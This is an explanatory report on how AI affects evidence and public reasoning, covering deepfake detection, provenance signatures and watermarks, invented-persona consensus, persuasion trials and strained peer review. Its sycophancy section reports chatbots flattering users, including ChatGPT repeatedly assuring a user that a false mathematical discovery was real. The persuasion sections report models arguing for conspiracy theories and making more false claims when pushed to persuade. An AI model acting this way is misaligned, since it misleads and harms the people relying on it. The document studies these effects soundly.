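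The bribe example shows how much accuracy is needed. Suppose a detector catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 10% of genuine videos. A genuine video appears and passes in 45% of cases when the bribe happened, and a forgery appears and passes in 0.5% of cases when it did not. A passing video is therefore 90 times as likely if the bribe happened, so the voter can be about 48% sure that it did. With a detector that catches 60% of forgeries and wrongly flags 20% of genuine videos, she can be only about 17% sure.

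Loth and colleagues surveyed 21 experts, who rated detection tools at about 3.4 out of 7, the lowest rating among five possible responses. These ratings are opinions, but they are consistent with the results of testing the tools.

### Invented people who fake a crowd

Besides forging videos of events, people can invent a crowd of online identities to misrepresent what the public thinks. Loth and colleagues call the result "synthetic consensus".

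To fake a consensus online, an operator sets up many accounts and gives each one a name, a history and a way of writing. A language model then writes posts and replies in character for each account, so that the accounts seem to reach agreement on their own. Earlier networks of fake accounts often repeated the same phrases, which helped platforms find them, but a model can word every post differently at almost no cost.

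These accounts work because readers assume that different people have formed their views separately. Five independent accounts that each support a claim with a likelihood ratio of 2 give a combined ratio of 2⁵ = 32, but if one operator runs all five, the combined ratio is at most 2. A reader who doesn't know that the accounts share an operator will be far too confident in the claim, even if every post is polite and contains no factual error.

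Such personas are in use. In June 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, probably based in China, that had used its models to write dozens of comments attacking a Taiwanese video game, and then an article claiming that the game had met with a widespread backlash. Its investigators did not generally find that AI increased engagement with such operations. Between late 2024 and early 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum as an experiment. Some of the invented commenters claimed personal experience, including one who posed as a rape victim. The forum's members learned of the experiment only after it had ended.

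These cases show that invented people can take part in online discussions without being recognised. They don't show how many such accounts exist, because investigators can count only the networks they catch. Loth and colleagues warn that researchers who use social media to study public opinion may end up studying the output of language models instead.

### The record in elections

Nineteen of the 21 experts in the same survey named election interference by deepfake video among their three most urgent risks. The record so far is less alarming. In December 2024, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a review of 78 deepfakes that the magazine *WIRED* had collected during that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For the other 39, they estimated that similar content would have been cheap to make without AI. The collection included only fakes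 that somebody had noticed, so it may have missed those in private messages.

In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake bulletin in the style of the public broadcaster RTÉ showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She denounced it, Meta removed it from Facebook, and she won by a wide margin. The correction arrived in time, but the fake shows the weakness in Harris's rule, which is that a forger can imitate a trusted source.

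In the same month, the US Senate Republicans' campaign committee released an advertisement in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, spoke a sentence he had actually said to a reporter. A fact-checker would find the quotation accurate, but the expression and tone of voice, which are what a video adds to a written quotation, were invented.

The US midterms on 3 November 2026 are the next large test. Counting fakes will not be enough to judge the test's outcome, because it leaves out genuine recordings that candidates dismiss as fake and corrections that reach voters too late.

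### Provenance records and watermarks

Provenance standards try to identify genuine files instead of catching fakes. The best known comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded in 2021. It works as follows:

1. A camera or editing program calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
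2. It stores the hash in a record with details such as the device and the edits, and signs the record with a secret digital key.
3. The viewer's software calculates the hash again and checks the signature. A mismatch means that someone has changed the file or the record.
4. Each later edit in compatible software adds another signed record, which preserves the file's history.

The signature confirms where a file came from but not that its content is true. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a picture on a screen. Screenshots lose the record, and many platforms remove it when users upload a file. Signing can also fail. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked its certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign an image it had not taken.

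In the bribe example, the effect of signatures depends heavily on how many genuine videos have them. Suppose 80% of genuine videos have a valid signature and forgers can get one for 1% of their fakes. A signed video then has a ratio of 40 ÷ 0.05 = 800, nearly as good as before the forgeries. An unsigned video has a ratio of 10 ÷ 4.95, or about 2, so a bystander who films real police violence on a phone too old to sign videos will find it harder to be believed. If only 5% of genuine videos are signed, an unsigned video keeps a ratio of about 9.6. Signing then does little harm to the bystander, but it also helps with very few videos.

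Watermarks take the opposite approach and mark AI-made content. In images, the generator changes pixels slightly, in ways that a detector can see but people cannot. For text, one method uses a secret rule to divide the possible next words into two halves at every step, and makes the model favour one half. About 50% of the words in ordinary writing fall in the favoured half. An ordinary 200-word text would have 150 or more favoured words less than once in a billion times, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a text that does. In a 20-word comment, 15 or more favoured words would occur by chance about once in 50 times, which is too often to justify accusing someone of using AI.

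Paraphrasing can remove a text watermark, and heavy editing can damage one in an image. People who run an open model on their own computers can switch the watermark off. The absence of a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person made something, especially since the most determined forgers are the least likely to leave one in.

Both systems are spreading, though mostly among the companies that make the tools. Google said in May 2025 that it had watermarked more than 10 billion items, and its Pixel 10 phone, released later that year, attaches C2PA records to photographs by default. In October 2025, *Washington Post* journalists uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a notice in the video's description. The experts whom Loth and colleagues surveyed preferred provenance to detection, but a signature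 helps little if the platform discards it before anyone can check it.

### Verdict on novelty

None of these harms is new in the sense defined earlier, because retouched photographs, false denials and invented supporters all worked before AI. The threat to recordings counts as amplified wherever somebody can question the person who made them or find other evidence. This is possible for most court exhibits and most footage from established newsrooms, though checking them now takes more work.

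Anonymous recordings with no witness and no record of their origin are the strongest candidates for a threshold. Viewers cannot reliably judge them by eye, and software restores only part of their value as evidence. Confirming the threshold would require estimating how often convincing forgeries turn up in real disputes, the figure that rose from 0.05% to 5% in the example.

On present evidence, AI amplifies the liar's dividend, since plain denials already worked and fact-checks can still cancel the liar's gain. A new experiment with current video generators could change that conclusion. The number of accounts that support a view is another possible threshold case. On a platform that does not check whether its users are separate people, that number may already be very weak evidence of public opinion, but nobody knows what share of the accounts are fake.

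## Measuring AI persuasion and what it does to argument

A voter who no longer trusts recordings or large numbers of online accounts can still judge each side's arguments herself. Chatbots now supply those arguments too, in private and for whichever side they are instructed to support. Researchers have measured how much these conversations change people's views, and their results bear on whether a convincing argument is still a good reason to believe something.

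### How a persuasion trial works

Most of the evidence comes from randomised trials with the same basic steps:

1. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100.
2. Software assigns each of them at random to a persuasive conversation or to a control group, which may chat about something neutral.
3. Everyone rates the statement again immediately.
4. Some trials ask once more, weeks or months later.
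5. The researchers pick out the factual claims in the conversations and check them.

The persuasive effect is the gap between the two groups' average ratings after the conversation. If both groups start at 50, and the treatment group ends at 60 and the control group at 51, the effect is 9 points, because people would have moved 1 point anyway. The same average could result if the conversation moved everyone by 9 points, or if it moved one person in five by 45 points and the rest not at all.

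### More facts, and more false ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three trials in which 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted people's views by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version. The two versions are probably the same size, so the difference seems to come from post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. Using ten times as much computing power in the original training predicted a gain of just 1.6 points.

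Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. Using 56,283 conversations, they taught a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. A second model then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one predicted to change their mind most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the 2024 version of GPT-4o.

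Using personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points to the persuasive effect on average. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence helped more, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Appeals to the participant's moral values were less effective than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

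The researchers checked 466,769 claims, mostly with a search-enabled model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81% as accurate. But instructing the newer GPT-4o to supply facts cut its accuracy from 78% to 62%. With the most persuasive combination of settings, the effect reached 15.9 points and the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

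The false claims were probably not what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to keep making factual claims runs out of accurate ones.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They ran four experiments with a total of 18,978 typed conversations and did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

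| Human persuaders | Their effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from one experiment, while the other leads are pooled from three. The 43 coached debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

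The AI's advantage was mainly speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and only tied with the coached debaters.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. So the AI was more than three times as effective, at least with small sums and in writing. The canvassers might have done better in person.

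### Persuasion towards the truth and away from it

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it with evidence tailored to their reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Most participants still believed the theory afterwards, however, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation among 1,297 people, and the effect held up in most of them.

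The 2024 paper is also under review. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the public dataset contained extra rows from a coding error, and that the analysis did not apply the screening rules as the paper described. The authors say the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and size, but *Science* was still evaluating them when it issued the notice. The paper originally reported 2,190 participants. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 include 2,044 with complete ratings before and after the conversation.

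Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a model is more persuasive when it argues for a true conclusion. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were each unsure about some conspiracy theory, and instructed a model to argue either for or against that theory. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be chance. The ordinary version, with safeguards, had about the same effects.

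Adding an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points and left the reduction at 11.0. Sometimes the model began to present the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. It could still mislead by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for the conspiracy in 88% to 97% of the conversations where they were supposed to, while GPT-5.2 did so in only 21%. Belief fell by 14 points among the people GPT-5.2 was supposed to convince. After a second conversation rebutted the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start.

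### Paid listeners, fading effects and scarce attention

Participants in these trials are paid, and most people do not debate policy with a chatbot in their free time. Participants in the 2025 trials could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. This suggests that the conversations held their interest, but not that people who had not signed up for a study would start one.

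The effects also fade. A month after the first of the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their attitude experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared within five months. A single conversation seems unlikely to change many minds for good, but one in the last weeks of an election campaign could still affect the vote. No one knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

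Votes may be harder to change than opinions on policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 people in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

The main obstacle is getting voters' attention. If a campaign got 2% of voters to talk to its chatbot, and each was still 1.9 points closer to the campaign's position months later, the average across the electorate would have moved by 0.04 points. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, including the cost of getting the voter's attention, compared with about $100 for conventional campaigning. At those prices AI would save campaigns money without transforming them, and the researchers also judged conventional methods much easier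 to expand.

But hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The companies that run these chatbots do not have to buy attention, so the difficulty of getting people's attention offers much less protection against a chatbot whose ordinary answers lean one way, whether by accident or because the company steers it.

### When a convincing argument stops being a reason

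The trials measure AI's effect on listeners, while *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, considers its effect on argument itself. The paper's premises are that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes and that such systems may well not be reliably truthful. If both hold, it argues, people will lose much of their justification for beliefs they form by listening to arguments.

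Suppose a resident is 50% sure that a planned bypass will reduce traffic, and then reads a convincing argument that it will. If people can find convincing arguments for 90% of true claims of this kind and 30% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, and she should now be 75% sure. If AI then lets people produce convincing arguments for 99% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones, the ratio falls to 1.1, and the same argument should make her only about 52% sure, even if every step is sound.

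Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, rather than evidence that the conclusion is false. For example, a nurse who learns that her thermometer reads 39 degrees for everyone can no longer treat its reading as evidence that her patient has a fever, though he may still have one.

The resident will go on trusting such arguments too much if she misses the change, and if she notices it, she will have to discount everyone's arguments, including the honest traffic engineer's. The paper adds that such systems encourage motivated reasoning, because a resident who already dislikes the bypass can ask for the best case against it and stop there.

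Skilled people such as lawyers have always been able to argue for either side, and courts handle this by hearing both. If the bypass's opponents have an equally good AI, the two arguments roughly cancel out and the resident stays near 50%, neither misled nor better informed. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, considers some worries about persuasive AI overblown, but fears that a few powerful actors will come to dominate the arguments in circulation. The resident would then hear mostly one side, and the arguments would no longer cancel out.

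She could also check the claims herself. But if a conversation contained 37 checkable claims and each took five minutes to verify, checking them all would take about three hours, while the conversations in the 2026 attitude experiments typically lasted 14 minutes.

### Will persuasiveness outrun truthfulness?

The evidence only partly supports the premise that AI will be far more persuasive than people. The AI was moderately more persuasive than debate champions, but it lost that lead when limited to human speed. Future models may deliver even more facts per minute, though listeners can take in only so many.

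The evidence for the premise about truthfulness is mixed. In the 2025 trials, the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But among models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more accurate, so greater capability does not by itself make models less accurate. In the 2026 trials, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

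Listeners apparently do little to push persuaders towards accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants' sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether persuasive AI is truthful will therefore depend mostly on the people who build and instruct it.

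Refusals like GPT-5.2's could make a convincing argument better evidence that a claim is true. If AI produced convincing arguments for 99% of true claims but, because of such refusals, for only 20% of false ones, the ratio would be about 5 and the resident could be 83% sure that the claim was true. This would help her only if she knew that the argument came from such a model. Anyone with an open model can remove its safeguards, and readers can seldom tell from a page of text which model wrote it. The premise that persuasiveness will outpace truthfulness is thus plausible for some systems, but the evidence does not show that it holds generally.

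### Sycophancy, or influence without a persuader

A chatbot can also change what people believe without being told to persuade them. Developers commonly train chatbots partly on human approval. People choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high predicted approval. Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with them 55% of the time when the two are otherwise equal. The reward model will score agreement slightly higher, and a chatbot trained to maximise that score may agree almost every time.

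Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors of which answers people preferred. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

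In October 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments with 1,604 participants, people who read or received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the sycophantic answers more highly. In experiments with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made participants more extreme in their political views and more certain of them. Participants tended to consider the chatbot that agreed with them unbiased and the one that disagreed biased.

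Costello and colleagues saw something similar in their first two experiments. Participants rated the AI as more collaborative, and its arguments as stronger, when it argued for the conspiracy they suspected than when it argued against it.

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead with true statements alone. In February 2026 Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths reported an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule behind sets of numbers. Suppose someone guesses "three even numbers in rising order" when the rule is really "three different even numbers in any order". If sets are picked at random under the real rule, one in six will be in rising order. Three rising sets in a row would then favour her guess by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 to 1, raising her confidence from 50% to over 99%. But if the chatbot picks only examples that fit her guess, they are no evidence for it. In the experiment,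 ordinary chatbots hindered discovery about as much as those told to be sycophantic. People who saw randomly chosen examples found the rule five times as often.

This can go much further in long conversations. In August 2025 *The New York Times* described how Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe he had discovered an enormously important mathematical formula. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it assured him the discovery was real. His belief collapsed after he described the discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that he was right close to zero.

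Cases like this show that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but not how often it happens. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 560,000 of 800 million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure does not measure harm from chatbots. In a 2026 simulation by Kartik Chandra and colleagues, even simulated users who updated their beliefs perfectly rationally could gradually become certain of a false belief when talking to a sycophantic chatbot. This could still happen when the chatbot could state only truths.

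### Do people lower their guard?

Psychologists use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the habit of checking what others say for reasons to doubt it. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026), Andrew Maynard proposes that chatbots bypass this vigilance without any deception. A person who explains a tax rule fluently has usually studied it, and one who helps patiently for an hour usually cares. Fluency and patience are informative in people because they take effort. A language model produces them with almost no effort, so although the chatbot really is fluent and helpful, these qualities no longer indicate understanding or good will.

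Maynard also suggests that people may leave evaluation to the chatbot itself, and that sycophantic training worsens the problem. He speculates that sophisticated thinkers could be more vulnerable than others.

Some existing studies bear on the hypothesis, although none was designed to test it. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeed even though people perceive them as AI, which suggests that people are still somewhat wary of AI. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations also work on people who think the AI is human, so the effect does not depend on special trust in machines.

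Warmth seems to matter less than the hypothesis implies. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their sense of being understood. Costello and colleagues found that better-educated participants and frequent AI users were somewhat harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI were easier to persuade. Education is a rough measure of sophistication, but so far the evidence leans against Maynard's speculation about sophisticated thinkers.

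### Verdict on novelty

Persuasion by chatbots amplifies an existing threat. Chatbots rely on the same facts that human persuaders use, and AI restricted to human speed did no better than coached debaters. Corrections and refusals still work, but someone has to provide them.

Arguments may lose their value as evidence at a threshold, when a convincing argument becomes almost as likely for a false claim as for a true one. The trials measure how far an argument moves people, but not those two probabilities. Whether the threshold is reached depends on how often people meet convincing arguments for false conclusions, and on whether they can still tell who is arguing and hear the other side.

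Sycophancy predates AI, as courtiers and employees have long told powerful people what they want to hear. AI amplifies the harm by making such flattery available to almost anyone at any hour. The old remedy, a second opinion from someone with no reason to flatter, eventually worked for Brooks. It would fail if the second opinion came from a chatbot with the same tendency to agree.

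## Measuring whether review keeps up with the volume of AI output

Most people won't spend three hours checking the claims in one chatbot conversation, and they leave difficult checking to institutions such as journals, courts, public agencies and software teams. AI has made it easier to send these institutions work to check, but each can measure whether its reviewers are keeping up.

### Five measurements for one institution

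An assessor needs five figures, both for a period before chatbots became common and for the present:

1. **Submissions:** how many items arrive each week.
2. **Reviewer hours:** how many hours reviewers work and how long they spend on each item, which together give the weekly capacity.
3. **Backlog:** how many items are waiting, and for how long.
4. **Error rate:** what share of good items reviewers reject, and what share of bad items they pass.
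5. **Share worth accepting:** how many items in a random sample of everything that arrives turn out to be good on close inspection.

The error rate is the hardest to measure, because measuring it requires a second review of the same work. In 2021, before ChatGPT, the AI conference NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about 23% of them. Without such a baseline, people may blame AI for errors that reviewers were already making.

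Suppose an institution can review 110 items a week and receives 100. If submissions double to 200, the backlog grows by 90 every week, and after ten weeks 900 items are waiting. If submissions then fall back to 100, reviewers can clear only 10 items of the backlog a week, so clearing all of it takes 90 weeks. An assessor should track the error rate as well as the backlog, in case reviewers are keeping the backlog down by reading faster.

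An influx of bad submissions can also lower the quality of accepted work, even if reviewers stay as careful as before. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of good work and 20% of bad. If 30 of 100 submissions are good, they accept 24 good items and 14 bad ones, so about 63% of accepted work is good. If 200 more bad submissions arrive, the share of submissions that are good falls from 30% to 10%. Reviewers still accept 24 good items, but they also accept 54 bad ones, so only about 31% of accepted work is good. To get back to 63%, they would have to accept only about 5% of bad work instead of 20%.

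A realistic estimate is that 10% of fully automated research is good. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources, describes a system that produced 166 complete papers. Of the 140 that went through structured review, only 11.4% averaged six or more on a conference-style scale.

### Polished writing as a sign of effort

An editor with a long queue needs a quick way to spot promising manuscripts. Good prose used to be modest evidence of careful research because it took effort to write.

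Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether complex writing is still a sign of a stronger paper. They analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024, and used a detector to identify abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. Among papers not flagged as AI-assisted, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among flagged papers they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

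This is strong evidence that polished writing has become a poor predictor of how reviewers will judge a paper. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the research, because papers from 2023 and 2024 had at most 18 months to get published, and some reviewers may have marked papers down for sounding like a chatbot.

Kusumegi and colleagues also estimated that researchers who adopted language models posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, three large preprint sites. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, object that the method would show an increase even if AI had no effect, because it dates adoption from an author's first abstract flagged for AI use.

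For example, suppose a researcher posts a paper in half of all months, at random, and the detector flags a random 40% of her papers. By definition, no month with a flagged paper can come before her "adoption", so months with papers are underrepresented in that period. She will appear to have posted in 37.5% of months before adoption and 50% afterwards, an increase of a third, though her posting rate has not changed. If the detector flagged only 10% of her papers, the false increase would be about 6%.

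In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) defend the association and point out that the criticism does not affect their other findings. The original paper had already warned against attributing the increase to AI. AI has probably raised output, but these figures do not establish by how much.

The estimated increase in papers was largest, at up to 89%, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom write in a second language. Some of their extra papers may be sound work that was previously too laborious to write up in English.

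### Journals and conferences

Submissions are growing much faster than they used to. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that Elsevier received about 20% more articles in 2025 than in 2024, and Springer Nature over 30% more. Submissions to arXiv rose by 14%. By comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by about 4% to 6% a year for much of the twentieth century. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that submissions to ICML, a large machine-learning conference, more than doubled between 2025 and 2026.

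Journals also have more trouble finding reviewers, though the usual statistic, the share of invitations that reviewers accept, exaggerates the problem. Achim cites industry data in which that share fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled over the same period, so reviewers agreed to write at least 2% more reviews in 2024 than in 2018. The supply of reviews may still have grown much more slowly than submissions.

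Some of those reviews now come from chatbots. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) cites an analysis that found 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026 very likely AI-generated, and *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) puts the number of such reviews at over 15,000. Counting them as human reviews would overstate how much checking people did.

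The most complete record for a single institution comes from the management journal *Organization Science*. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined its 6,957 initial submissions and 10,389 of its reviews since January 2021. Submissions were 42% higher in 2024 and 2025 than in the two years before; during the Covid pandemic, they rose 20%. The number with little or no AI writing fell, while the number with more AI writing grew. But some authors who now use AI would have submitted a paper anyway, so this shift does not prove that AI caused the whole increase.

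Gartenberg and colleagues also report that writing quality declined, using the same readability score as Kusumegi and colleagues. Gartenberg's team treats long words and sentences as bad writing, while Kusumegi's team treats them as complexity, which used to be associated with success. Both teams find that manuscripts have become harder to read.

*Organization Science* has coped so far. The Brighter Side of News' *AI is flooding peer review* reports that the journal's published articles remain overwhelmingly human-written, and that it increased its deputy editors from six to eleven. That is an 83% increase, while submissions rose 42%. Smaller journals may not be able to recruit five more volunteer editors.

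Achim uses a mathematical model to test whether good editing alone could solve the problem. In the model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only its scope, or how ambitious it looks. Ambitious projects used to take a lot of effort, which deterred weaker researchers from imitating stronger ones. As production gets easier, the editor has to demand broader projects to tell the two apart, and broader projects take longer to review. Reviewers also volunteer less when their time yields less verified knowledge. Past a certain point, easier production cannot increase verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. That reduction would never happen if the editor could observe quality directly. The model shows that such a bottleneck is possible, but it does not estimate how close any journal is to one.

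*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports a more reassuring finding. It analysed about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and concluded that the systemic impact of language models on research remained limited. But it focuses on the language of papers, and the number of manuscripts a journal has to review can double without any change in their vocabulary.

### Software

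Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

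| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Pull requests that received any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that received an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

AI accounts for only part of the increase. In their main estimate, He and colleagues find that using AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 because the company also had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, and the number with no written comment from a human reviewer quadrupled from about 61 to about 245.

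The share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But programmers revert a change only when somebody notices a problem, so the revert rate could stay flat while quality declines. Suppose 5% of 1,000 changes are faulty and programmers notice a fifth of the faulty ones. They revert 10 changes, or 1% of the total, and 40 faults remain. Later, 10% of 3,100 changes are faulty, but programmers notice only a tenth of them. They revert 31 changes, still 1%, and 279 faults remain. To rule this out, the company would have to inspect a random sample of merged changes several months later.

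The evidence that reviewers neglect AI-written code is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by a person with AI received no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that humans typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few very active users of AI may account for it. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per line on all kinds of code, which suggests that they are paying less attention in general.

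Some software projects also pay outsiders who report security flaws. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program installed on billions of devices, had done so since 2019. In January 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the share of reports describing a real flaw had fallen from more than 15% to below 5%. The team now had to read at least 20 reports to find one flaw, where seven had been enough, and it stopped paying for reports at the end of the month. By April, Stenberg said the reports were much better, but there were so many that they took up hours of his day. A higher share of good submissions improves what gets accepted without reducing the backlog.

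### Consultations and courts

Public agencies, which often must consider whatever citizens send, faced floods of comments and requests before chatbots. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in a 2017 federal consultation on internet regulation were fake. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount that after the 2020 election, activists sent local offices so many records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections.

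Officials used to be able to group mass comments by their duplicate wording and deal with them together, but a language model can word each one differently. An official can read one letter and count the names on its 10,000 copies in minutes, while reading 10,000 different letters for three minutes each takes 500 hours. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI could overwhelm agencies in this way, but they do not count how many agencies it has overwhelmed.

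There is better data on errors in court filings than on delays in court cases. In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales described a claim for about £89 million in which 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. By spring 2026, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 1,000 cases worldwide in which courts had dealt with AI-invented material. A judge can find an invented case by looking it up, and can fine the lawyer responsible, but someone also has to look up the genuine authorities, of which there were 27 in the £89 million claim. The database does not show how many false citations courts missed, or whether cases now take longer.

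### AI reviewers

Institutions can also use AI to check submissions. In the largest trial so far, the AI conference AAAI-26 gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). The AI gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. Wang and colleagues report that it finished in less than 24 hours, and that survey respondents often preferred its reviews for technical accuracy. Their preference is encouraging, but it does not measure how many errors the AI missed.

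AI can also improve human reviews. In a randomised experiment at ICLR 2025, 18,946 reviews received AI suggestions, and the reviewers revised about 27% of those reviews. Judges found the revised versions clearer and more informative.

AI reviews are weaker where the task needs expert judgement. An early system based on GPT-4 struggled to criticise methods in depth. At *Organization Science*, Gartenberg and colleagues found that AI-written reviews focused more on theory and less on data than human ones. According to The Brighter Side of News, human reviews there correlated with editors' decisions, but reviews with heavy AI use did not. People had produced most of the AI reviews with ordinary chatbots, so a system built for the task might do better.

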